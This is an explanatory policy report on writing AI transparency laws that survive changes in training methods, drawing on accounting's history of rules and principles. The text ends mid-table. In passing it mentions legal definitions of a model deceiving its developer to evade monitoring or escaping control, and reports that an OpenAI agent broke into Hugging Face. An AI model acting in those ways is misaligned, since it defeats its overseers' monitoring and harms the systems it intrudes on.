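# Writing AI transparency requirements that survive changes in how models are trained

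## What AI transparency laws require and how training methods have changed

AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to tell the public or a government office such things as how they test models for dangerous abilities, or that something has gone badly wrong. For the most part, these laws set no safety standard that models must meet, and they don't require companies to get permission before a release. The hope is that outsiders who can see what a developer is doing will press it to do better, and that governments will hear of trouble early. As of December 2026, the four most important of these laws are one part of the European Union's AI Act and statutes in California, New York and Illinois.

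Anyone drafting a transparency law has four decisions to make. The first is whom the law covers. The provision that settles this is called the coverage test, and it should exclude projects such as a student's coursework. The second is what developers disclose and to whom, because some information, such as a security weakness, is safer in a regulator's files than on a website. The third is when each disclosure is due, which may be a fixed date, a number of hours after an accident, or the day a model goes on sale. The fourth is who checks compliance, which could be a regulator with powers to inspect, an auditor whom the developer hires, or a state attorney general who sues afterwards.

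### The four laws

All four laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, to determine what they cover. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The laws give the totals as powers of ten. 10^25 is a 1 with 25 zeros after it, and 10^26 is ten times as much.

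The EU's AI Act includes rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes two compute thresholds. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model that generates text, images or video counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model belongs to a stricter class with "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that every provider of a general-purpose model must keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also act against risks such as cyberattacks and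 loss of human control.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself and order a provider to make changes. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These powers took effect days after an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first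 requests for information* (Mätzler).

The three American laws share most of their vocabulary, which comes from California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. A frontier model is a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying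 out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must address ten topics, including the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers must report basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, and large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers must also send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's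 Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents are actual harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries that follow from stolen model weights or loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), and the state's first yearly review of the law's definitions is due by January 1, 2027.

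New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 but complained that it would place "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed in March 2026 bring the law close to California's, with nearly identical wording for the coverage test, the framework and the transparency report. The two laws differ in timing and oversight. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them,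 renew it every two years and share the cost of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can write regulations, including further reporting requirements. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the first state law to require an outside audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Each year, a large frontier developer will have to hire an auditor and give it unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The rest of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is mostly similar to the other two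 states' laws. It has New York's penalties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which starts when the developer reasonably believes one has occurred. The law does not take effect until January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit become compulsory a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

The same law firm thinks the three states have in effect set a national standard, because frontier developers will operate in them anyway. Congress could still undo that. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft in June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft in September that would override state AI laws and give the federal government power to block a release.

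### How developers make a model

The models these laws cover are very long lists of numbers, called weights, that determine how the software turns an input into an output. Training means adjusting the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model, split into tokens (words or parts of words). After each batch, the training software adjusts the weights slightly so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it is not very good at following instructions.

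Engineers call all training after pretraining "post-training." Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, something scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An automatic check can score a piece of code or the answer to a mathematics problem. For vaguer tasks, the score often comes from a reward model, a separate model the developer has trained to grade.

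A trained model also uses computing power whenever it answers or acts, and this is called inference compute. A model can produce a short answer straight away, or first write out thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning, try several approaches and check them, which uses more compute and often gives a better result. Developers also surround models with software that lets them search the web, run code or work through a long task in steps.

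A rule of thumb gives a sense of the quantities. Pretraining takes about six operations per weight per token, roughly two to run the model and four to work out the adjustment:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

A model with 500 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of pretraining text needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's higher threshold and below the American one. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those count. Running the finished model takes about two operations per weight per token, or 10^12 for each token it writes. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes 10^15 FLOP, and a 100,000-token answer takes 10^17. No amount of ordinary use like this adds to the model's training compute.

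### Five changes in method

When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to an estimate the research group Epoch AI published in a 2025 article co-written with people from Google DeepMind. A training paradigm is the prevailing way of producing capable models, including which stages contribute most to their abilities. The paradigm dominated by pretraining has been shifting in five ways that matter for anyone drafting a law. Some of these changes have clearly happened, and others have only begun. Developers publish little about how they divide their computing power, so most of the hard numbers below date from 2025.

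Developers now do far more reinforcement learning relative to pretraining than they used to. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a 2024 mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as pretraining had. Growth at the pace Epoch AI described cannot last, because once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of a developer's compute, it can only grow as fast as the total, but even a short period of such growth is enough to change the proportions. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether reinforcement learning already uses more compute than pretraining at the leading developers, and a frontier model that depends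 little on pretraining is still only a future possibility.

Models also use much more compute when they run. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions where GPT-4o had scored 48%, and Epoch AI attributes the gain to reasoning training together with longer reasoning at inference. Epoch's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. Access to tools raises scores further without extra training. By late 2026, all of this is ordinary practice. The budget for running a system may eventually explain more of what it can do than its training does.

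Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In the narrow technical sense, the new model learns to copy the probabilities that the older model assigns to each possible next token. The term is also used more loosely for training on text the older model has written. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one, and by 2025 the technique was becoming standard among leading developers. The original RAISE bill in the New York State Senate counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, but the amended text omits this language. It is unclear whether a model distilled with little compute can be among the most capable models or only come close to them.

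Learning that continues after release is the least developed of the five. Developers have long continued training models after launch and released the results as new versions. The state laws also work by version, requiring a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Some products store notes about a user and feed them back to the model later, which changes its behavior but not its weights. No frontier model yet appears to have weights that keep changing while it is in use.

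The last change is that AI systems already do a good deal of the work of building their successors. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text that GPT-4o had written, and Epoch AI estimates that producing such text took about a quarter of the pretraining budget. The makers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used models to generate whole practice environments for post-training, including the tasks and the marking schemes. Developers also use models to filter and grade training data. Rijo notes that OpenAI's safety framework lists self-improvement among the abilities the company tracks. AI systems may eventually choose the design, run the experiments and train the next model while people mostly look on.

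Suppose a law covered any model trained on more than ten trillion words of text. In 2023 that might have picked out roughly the right companies. Now it could miss a developer that spends its money on reinforcement learning instead, or one that distils a rival's model, even if their models were no weaker. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, advised lawmakers to make sure they can replace a measure entirely as well as update its threshold. That helps once a measure has failed, but the old wording remains law until someone notices the failure and acts on it. Accountants and financial regulators have dealt with this difficulty for decades, using both very precise and very broad requirements. Their record is the best evidence available on which wordings keep their meaning under all five changes, a question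 that applies to every part of an AI transparency law.

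## How rules differ from principles

A law can order drivers to stay under 55 miles per hour, or it can order them to drive at a reasonable speed. The 55 limit is a rule. Legislators decide in advance what it requires, and a police officer can check compliance with a radar gun. The duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. It names a general quality that driving should have, and a court decides afterwards what that required of a particular driver in the conditions at the time.

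Cunningham (2007) points out in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems" in Corporate Law* that the vocabulary is confusing. Many legal writers call a requirement like "reasonable speed" a standard. Accountants use "standard" for an official body's pronouncement on how companies should report something, such as leases, and that pronouncement may contain rules, principles or both. It is safest to use the word only for the accountants' documents. Official names add to the confusion. In the United States, one of the vaguest provisions in securities law, a general ban on fraud, is called Rule 10b-5, and the "generally accepted accounting principles" include many rules.

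Any rule fits its purpose imperfectly. A speed limit meant for safety is over-inclusive when it stops a careful driver from doing 60 on an empty road, and under-inclusive when it allows 55 in thick fog. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that having rules at all means accepting such misfits. A rule is a generalization, and officials who set it aside whenever it fits badly no longer have a rule. A limit on training compute can go wrong in the same two ways, by covering a large but harmless model or by missing a small but dangerous one. A principle such as "drive at a reasonable speed" avoids this in theory, since a dangerous speed is never reasonable, but the people who apply it can still make mistakes.

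### Four properties that people run together

The term "rules-based" can refer to how precise a requirement is, how many exceptions it has, how much official guidance comes with it, or whether lawmakers settled its content in advance. These properties often appear together, but a drafter can choose each separately.

Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, illustrates the effects of precision with three ways to regulate how a stockbroker handles customers' orders. The first is a bright line, or simple numerical cut-off, which requires the broker to carry out every order of under 10,000 securities within one business day. A broker can evade it by bundling small orders into a large one. It may also hurt the customers it should protect, because some orders fetch a better price if the broker spreads them over several days. The second is a principle that the broker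 must treat customers fairly. This is hard to evade, but a broker who wants to follow it has to weigh many circumstances. The third keeps the one-day deadline, defines "customer" and "order", and lists cases in which the broker may take longer. If the drafters chose the right conditions, this version fits its purpose better than the bright line, but it is harder to apply, and every list leaves gaps.

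Black thinks lawyers are too quick to equate precision with certainty. More exact wording makes it easier to predict what a regulator will accept, but past a certain point each added detail creates new gaps and new chances for two provisions to conflict. Certainty depends on whether the regulator, the company and any court share an understanding of what the words mean, and nobody can tell that from the text alone. Cunningham's example is the Sherman Antitrust Act, the American law against "restraint of trade". The phrase is vague, but lawyers have argued over it for so long that it now works much like a rule.

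Exceptions and guidance can also cause problems. In 2003, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US financial markets, gave the example of an accounting standard on mergers. The standard allowed companies to use a method called pooling of interests only if the deal met 12 conditions, nearly all of them bright lines. One company had to buy at least 90% of the other by exchanging shares, and giving an employee a single restricted share at the wrong time could disqualify the deal. According to the staff, bright lines often define exceptions, and exceptions lead to different treatment of similar transactions. Accountants then ask for guidance to sort out the inconsistencies, and the guidance gives companies more material to work around. But bright lines don't always come with many exceptions, and principles can attract guidance too. A speed limit is a bright line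 with hardly any exceptions, and a regulator can publish hundreds of pages of guidance on a principle that contains no number.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats timing as the real difference between a rule and a principle. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and a judge or regulator gives a principle its content afterwards. Both this paper and *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separate timing from how detailed a law is. For example, a legislature can set a formula with 40 variables in advance, and a judge can apply a simple test afterwards, such as deciding that anything over 30 miles per hour was too fast in the fog.

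If Kaplow is right, much of the poor fit that people blame on rules comes from their simplicity. A speed limit that varied with fog, rain and traffic would still be a rule, and it would fit its purpose much better than a flat 55 mph. But lawmakers can only write in the conditions they foresee, which is a serious limit for AI because engineers keep changing how they build models.

Cunningham is less sure that timing cleanly separates rules from principles, because lawmakers word every provision before the conduct it covers and officials apply every provision afterward. The amount of discretion a provision gives is also an imperfect test, because discretion tends to move elsewhere when a law removes it. Sentencing guidelines, for instance, leave judges less choice over punishment and give prosecutors more power through their choice of charge. Cunningham instead places provisions on a single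 scale from precise to vague. That scale is convenient for sorting existing laws, but a drafter still needs to know which of the four properties is causing a problem, because shortening the guidance will not fix a badly placed cut-off.

### When a rule is worth its cost

Kaplow's article also offers a way to choose between rules and principles, by comparing what it costs lawmakers to write a requirement, companies to work out what it means for them, and officials to decide whether companies complied. Rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to investigate the subject and make the decisions in advance. Principles usually cost more to apply, because each company and each official has to repeat some of that work.

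Society pays the writing cost once and the other costs every time someone applies the law, so the number of applications decides which form is cheaper. A rule is the better buy if

n > (W_r − W_p) / (A_p − A_r)

Here n is the number of applications, W_r and W_p are the costs of writing the rule and the principle, and A_r and A_p are the combined costs to the company and the regulator of applying each once.

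Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that a rule about risk reports would cost $2 million to write, including technical studies and hearings, and a principle would cost $300,000. Each application costs $20,000 under the rule and $120,000 under the principle, mostly for lawyers and officials' time. The rule costs $1.7 million more to write but saves $100,000 per application, so it breaks even after 17 applications.

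| | Rule | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | $2,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Each application | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Total if six developers apply it once | $2,120,000 | $1,020,000 |
| Total if 6,000 firms apply it once | $122,000,000 | $720,300,000 |

The principle costs less than half as much as the rule for six developers, but about six times as much for 6,000 firms. Spending $2 million to settle a question in advance makes little sense if the question will come up only six times.

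The American AI laws put most of their duties on a few very large developers, which would probably favor principles if each developer applied a requirement only once. But one developer can apply a requirement many times, and n counts every application. California, for example, normally requires a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months. Six developers would file 24 summaries a year, which is more than the break-even point of 17. The true break-even point is probably higher, though, because a developer that has already worked out what a principle requires won't pay the full $120,000 the next time, and neither will the regulator.

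Kaplow adds that when people can find out cheaply what the law requires, more of them do so and act on it. A principle may leave some of them unsure what it requires. This matters a lot for a law that covers thousands of small businesses, but probably less for companies with large legal departments, which can afford to find out.

This comparison leaves out two things that matter a great deal for AI, one of which is evasion. The formula assumes that the rule and the principle achieve the same result, but if half of the covered companies find a way around the rule, it achieves only half as much. Principles have a similar problem, because a developer usually knows better than its regulator what a precaution would cost and can use that advantage to argue that the precaution was unreasonable.

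The formula also assumes that a rule stays useful once lawmakers have paid for it. If six developers each apply the rule in the example once a year, they take almost three years to reach 17 applications. If a change in training methods makes the rule useless after 18 months, it never pays for itself, and lawmakers have to pay for a new one.

### Why whole systems resist the labels

Many people go further and describe entire bodies of law as rules-based or principles-based. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, people commonly called American accounting rules-based and international accounting principles-based, usually to criticize the American kind. Cunningham thinks these labels are useless for anything as large as a legal system.

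Counting the vague provisions in a system, which is the obvious way to label it rules-based or principles-based, does not show how officials apply its provisions. Cunningham quotes Schauer's contrast between legal cultures in which judges read rules literally and those in which they readily bend a rule to reach the right result. Schauer placed the United States closer to the flexible end, contrary to its reputation in accounting. Black, drawing on another of Schauer's articles, writes that regulators tend to make rules less rigid and principles more precise. Rules and principles may therefore differ less after ten years of use than they do on paper.

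Counting also misses how provisions work together. American law restricts insider trading, meaning trading by people with private knowledge of a company, through both a rule and a principle. The rule makes directors and certain other insiders give up any profit from buying and selling their company's shares within six months, whatever their intentions. The principle is a broad ban on fraud, which courts have read as forbidding a much wider group to trade on important information the public does not have. The rule gives certainty about a few people and a fixed period, and the principle covers cases the rule misses. Neither label describes the combination, or a traffic law that requires people to drive at a reasonable speed but never above 35.

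Black accepts much of this, and separates the wording of a regime from the way officials run it, because a rulebook full of principles does not show how a regulator behaves. British Columbia, for example, passed a law written as principles in 2004 but never brought it into force, and its securities regulator went on to change how it monitored and enforced the detailed rules it already had. Black also cites a study by the legal scholar David Kershaw, which found that the British and American accounting provisions relevant to Enron were almost identical, even though British regulators had presented theirs as principles-based.

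Cunningham's preferred explanation for why the labels survive is that they are good advertising for places and institutions that compete for business or authority. That explanation may be incomplete, but the objection to the labels is convincing when they are applied to entire systems. It is much weaker when they are applied to single provisions, which are what drafters write.

### The SEC staff's middle form

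The merger example comes from a study that Congress ordered in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, its main response to Enron and the other accounting scandals of the time. Congress wanted to know whether American accounting should adopt a principles-based system. The SEC's staff said it should, though they meant something specific by "principles-based", and the Commission itself took no view.

The staff rejected standards that consist almost entirely of principles, because accountants would have too little guidance, similar companies would report similar transactions differently, and regulators might dispute an honest judgment years later. The staff instead proposed "objectives-oriented" standards. Such a standard states its purpose, clearly defines which transactions it covers, and gives enough detail for accountants to apply it consistently. It has few exceptions, if any, and no percentage tests.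 It also follows from a general framework, so that different standards don't conflict.

Of the four properties, the staff wanted to keep a moderate amount of guidance and remove bright lines and most exceptions. They thought this might even require less judgment than detailed rules do. An accountant following detailed rules still has to judge which of several overlapping exceptions applies, while one following an objectives-oriented standard would judge how best to show what a transaction really amounted to.

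The SEC staff had no direct evidence that this would work, and they acknowledged that nobody could test it properly before adopting it. They also defined the middle form as the "optimal" one, with an "appropriate" amount of guidance, so it is better partly by definition. Whoever writes the next standard still faces the hard question of how much detail is appropriate. The staff expected smaller benefits without the other reforms in the same Act, such as a new body to inspect auditors and a requirement that chief executives certify their companies' accounts. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting standards, agreed with the recommendations, according to IAS Plus' *FASB response on principles-based accounting* (2004).

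### Three AI provisions

The threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which all three American AI laws use, is about as pure a rule as a legislature could write. The number is exact, and the definition makes no exception for models that turn out to be harmless. A developer can estimate before training starts whether a model will cross the threshold. Developers may still need guidance on what to count, such as whether to include abandoned training runs. The threshold's weakness, like that of the broker's limit of 10,000 securities, is that it depends on a quantity that may be a poor guide to what lawmakers care about.

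A duty on developers to describe "whether and how" they assess some risk is a rule about disclosure, although it sounds open-ended and many people would call it a principle. An official can check compliance by seeing whether the description is there. A developer that wrote "we do not assess this risk" would have complied, because the rule leaves the substance of the answer to the developer. If the law instead required a developer to show that it assesses the risk *adequately*, someone would have to decide afterwards what was adequate, and the duty would become a principle.

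A duty to report "material" changes is a principle, since nobody can list in advance every change that will matter. Cunningham explains that in securities law, a fact is material when a reasonable investor would quite likely give it weight when deciding whether to buy or sell. Courts have applied that test for decades. Regulators have also settled some cases in advance, for example by requiring anyone who owns 5% or more of the votes in a public company to disclose it. AI developers have far less to go on, because the laws are new and it is unclear who should take the place of the reasonable investor. The word "material" is therefore vaguer in an AI law than in a securities law, at least for now. California gives developers 30 days to publish a materially changed framework, which combines a principle about which changes count with a rule about when to report them.

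Only the compute line refers to how developers build models. The other two provisions would read the same if every developer stopped pretraining, although one is a rule and the other a principle.

### The argument for principles

The popular case for writing technology law as principles starts from the pace of change. Britain's Financial Services Authority used a version of it in 2007. Black lists the four reasons the regulator gave for relying more on principles:

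- Detailed rules had failed to prevent misconduct such as the mis-selling of financial products.
- Requirements about outcomes adapt better to a changing market.
- Senior managers and small firms find principles easier to understand.
- A thick rulebook encourages firms to follow the letter of the rules and forget the spirit.

The point about adapting to change applies most directly to AI. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with principles and adding rules over time. As an example of a specific rule, it gives a requirement to fine-tune models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that relies on people's ratings of a model's answers. A requirement like that could go out of date as training methods change.

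Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion, and different evidence bears on each:

1. **Training methods change faster than legislatures amend statutes.** What matters here is how long lawmakers and regulators have taken to revise other requirements that went out of date, and whether anyone besides the legislature had the power to do it.
2. **Rules refer to methods, so they lose their meaning when methods change.** The evidence is in the AI laws themselves, whose rules include revenue tests and reporting deadlines as well as compute thresholds.
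3. **Principles refer to purposes, which stay the same.** Accounting offers a check on how much protection this gives, because standard setters have replaced some precise tests with looser ones, and it is possible to compare what companies did before and after.
4. **Enforcers can apply purposes reliably.** Britain's attempt to supervise financial firms through principles bears directly on this, and Black (2010), in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*, follows it into the financial crisis. So does the long American experience of deciding which facts are material.
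5. **Legislators should therefore write transparency laws as principles.** Even if all four premises are true, this holds for a whole law only if it holds separately for the coverage test, the disclosures and the deadlines, because a legislature can write each of them in a different form.

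## How companies avoided precise accounting rules, and whether looser ones stopped them

Much of the case for principles assumes that companies can get around a numerical test more easily than a stated purpose. For decades, American accounting standards used exact numerical tests to decide when a company had to report certain debts, and companies worked hard to stay just outside them. Other countries used looser wording for the same transactions, so researchers could compare the results.

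### Keeping to the letter of the law

*When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) uses the term "creative compliance" for obeying the wording of a law in a way that defeats its purpose. The paper draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and officials in Britain and Australia, and on McBarnet's joint research with Christopher Whelan into company accounts. A taxpayer who hides cash has no defense once the tax office finds it, whereas a company that has rearranged a transaction to fit an exemption can produce a legal opinion in its favor, and often nobody challenges it. If a court rejects the argument, the company has lost a dispute about interpretation, and few people will accuse it of fraud.

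One of McBarnet's examples is about bonuses. British employers had to pay national insurance, a kind of payroll tax, on salaries but not on shares, so some financial firms paid large bonuses in shares that staff could sell at once. When the government extended the tax to anything traded on a recognized exchange, employers switched to fine wine, which staff could also sell at once but which wasn't traded on a recognized exchange.

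A parent company has to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its own accounts, so that it can't hide them in a separate company. Under British law in the 1980s, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board. Suppose A and its bank each take half the shares and appoint half the directors, but A's directors get two votes each. B is not legally A's subsidiary, even though A's directors can win every board vote. B can then borrow heavily for a risky takeover without the debt appearing in A's accounts. Companies like B were called orphan subsidiaries, and well-known British companies used them routinely.

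McBarnet thinks creative compliance needs both a badly drafted law and people who treat the law as material to work with and have the money or expertise to do so.

### Leases at 89.9%

A company that borrows money to buy a truck reports the truck as an asset and the loan as a debt, while a company that rents a truck for a weekend reports neither. Long leases fall in between, because the customer may use up most of the truck's life without owning it. As Imhoff and Thomas pointed out in 1988, a lease can pass any share of the risks of ownership to the customer, but the accounting rules treated every lease as either a purchase or a rental.

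The American standard, FAS 13, dates from 1976. It required a company to report a lease on its balance sheet, as a "capital lease", if the lease met any one of four tests:

- The company would own the asset when the lease ended.
- The company could buy the asset at a bargain price.
- The lease would run for at least 75% of the asset's expected life.
- The present value of the minimum payments came to at least 90% of the asset's market value.

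Any other lease was an "operating lease". The company recorded the rent as it fell due and mentioned future payments only in a footnote.

The 90% test uses present value because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today. For n equal yearly payments and an interest rate r,

present value = payment × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

Suppose a company leases a $10 million machine for seven years of its ten-year useful life, pays at the end of each year, and uses an interest rate of 8%. Each dollar of yearly rent then has a present value of about $5.21. Rent of $1,728,652 a year has a present value of $9 million, which is exactly 90% of the machine's value, so the company must report a $9 million debt. If the rent is about $1,920 a year lower, at $1,726,731, its present value is $8.99 million, or 89.9%, and the company reports no debt.

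If the company has $40 million of other assets and $20 million of other debts, its debts equal 59% of its assets with the machine on the balance sheet and 50% without it. A lender who looked only at that ratio would judge the company quite differently in the two cases.

Companies could get the same result without lowering the rent. They could pay an insurer to guarantee the machine's resale value, which reassured the owner but didn't count as a payment by the company. They could tie part of the rent to sales, since the test covered only minimum payments. They could also argue for a higher interest rate. Rent of $1.75 million a year comes to 91.1% of the machine's value at 8% interest but 88.1% at 9%, which is enough to bring the same contract under the limit.

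*How Leases Play A Shadowy Role In Accounting*, a 2004 newspaper article, describes how the railroad Union Pacific financed a building. Its lease during construction guaranteed 89.9% of the building costs, and the lease it signed afterwards guaranteed 85%. Neither lease appeared on the company's balance sheet. Union Pacific reported about $8 billion of debt on the balance sheet and about $3 billion of operating lease commitments in the footnotes.

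Other companies did the same as Union Pacific. In a staff report to Congress, the SEC (2005) described leases as clustering just short of the bright lines. The staff estimated that American public companies had committed to about $1.25 trillion in future payments under operating leases, according to Posner, a lawyer at the firm Cooley. CFO magazine reported that about 63% of public companies used operating leases and only 22% used capital leases.

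These figures don't show how much of the leasing was avoidance. The $1.25 trillion is a total of cash payments over many years, so the equivalent debt would have been smaller, and many companies sign short leases because they need an office only briefly. But Imhoff and Thomas found that companies moved from capital leases to operating leases and other kinds of financing after FAS 13 came in, which is hard to explain by a sudden change in their need for equipment.

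David Tweedie, who led the international standard setters, said he had an ambition to fly on a plane that was actually on the airline's balance sheet, according to The CFO's *Time to decide* (2006). The rules changed in 2019, after a reform that took decades. Under the international standard, IFRS 16, and its American counterpart, ASC 842, companies now put almost all leases on the balance sheet. A review of the international standard seven years later was largely favorable, according to INTHEBLACK's *Lease reporting standard leads to better information*.

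The reform kept a rule rather than replacing it with a principle, but moved the cutoff so that avoiding it has greater drawbacks. Deloitte's *FASB's New Standard Brings Most Leases Onto the Balance Sheet* explains that companies can still leave off short-term leases, generally those of 12 months or less. An airline could keep its planes off the balance sheet by leasing them for a year at a time, but it would risk losing them every year.

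Some room for avoidance remains. Rent that depends on use, such as airport charges based on passenger numbers, can stay off the balance sheet, and some companies have switched from leasing equipment to borrowing money and buying it. The CFA Institute points out that the American standard also still sorts leases into two kinds, which affects how companies report their expenses. The standard's guidance accepts the old 75% and 90% thresholds as one reasonable way to sort them. The thresholds are now a safe harbor, meaning that following them counts as compliance, but they no longer determine whether a debt appears on the balance sheet.

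### Enron and the 3% convention

Companies often set up a separate entity, called a special-purpose entity, for a single purpose such as owning a power plant or a pool of loans. In the 1990s, an American company could leave such an entity out of its own accounts if an independent investor controlled it and had put in equity worth at least 3% of its assets. The investor's money also had to be at risk. An entity with $100 million of assets could therefore have $3 million from an outside investor and $97 million of debt, and the company that set it up would report none of that debt, even if it had promised to cover losses.

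Enron used many of these entities. In 1997 it set up one called Chewco to buy a pension fund's share of a joint investment for $383 million, so the required 3% in outside equity came to about $11.5 million. A committee of Enron's directors reported in 2002 that nearly all of this had come from Barclays, through loans that Enron treated as equity, and that Barclays had insisted on $6.6 million in cash reserves as security. The money protected by those reserves wasn't at risk, so the outside equity fell far short of 3%. In November 2001, Enron added Chewco and the joint investment to its accounts for every year back to 1997, which raised its reported debt by hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It filed for bankruptcy the next month.

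Chewco broke the 3% convention, so it is an odd example to use for the common claim that Enron proves precise rules invite evasion. The convention was certainly too generous, but once the reserves came to light, showing that Chewco belonged in Enron's accounts took little more than subtraction. A vaguer test might have left Enron more room to argue.

In 2003, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) replaced the convention with Interpretation 46. Bosco's white paper for the leasing industry lists the change among the responses to Enron. A company now had to include an entity in its accounts if it would bear most of the entity's expected losses or receive most of its expected gains. This test came closer to identifying who really backed the entity, but it still had a cut-off at one half, and companies calculated the expected losses themselves.

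Banks soon found a way around this calculation. Suppose a bank expected a $1 billion pool of loans to lose $1 million. It could sell an outside investor a note that absorbed the first $600,000 of losses. The investor then bore most of the *expected* loss, so the bank could leave the whole pool off its balance sheet, even though the bank would bear most of the losses if the loans did far worse than expected. In 2009, FASB replaced the calculation with a looser test of control. Under that test, a company controls an entity if it has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's results and a potentially significant stake in those results.

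The Enron case can't show whether looser wording would have helped. Kershaw found that the relevant British and American provisions were almost identical, so there is no clean comparison between a country with the precise rule and one without it.

### Lehman's Repo 105

The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), written for the bankruptcy court, explained that Lehman had for several years made its debts look smaller at the end of each quarter. It did this with repurchase agreements, or repos, in which a bank hands over securities such as government bonds in exchange for cash and agrees to buy them back a short time later. A repo is in effect a loan secured by the bonds, and accountants normally treat it as one, so the bonds stay on the bank's balance sheet and the cash it owes appears as a debt.

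In an ordinary repo, Lehman handed over about $102 of bonds for every $100 of cash. In the version it called Repo 105, it handed over at least $105 and recorded the deal as a sale of the bonds, with a contract to buy them back. The bonds left its balance sheet, and it recorded no debt for the cash. It used the cash to pay off other debts, then borrowed again a few days into the new quarter to buy the bonds back.

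Suppose a bank has $1,000 million of assets, $950 million of debts and $50 million that belongs to its shareholders. It raises $200 million through a repo and uses the cash to pay off other debts. Its reported position depends on which kind of repo it uses:

| $ million | Before | After an ordinary repo | After Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
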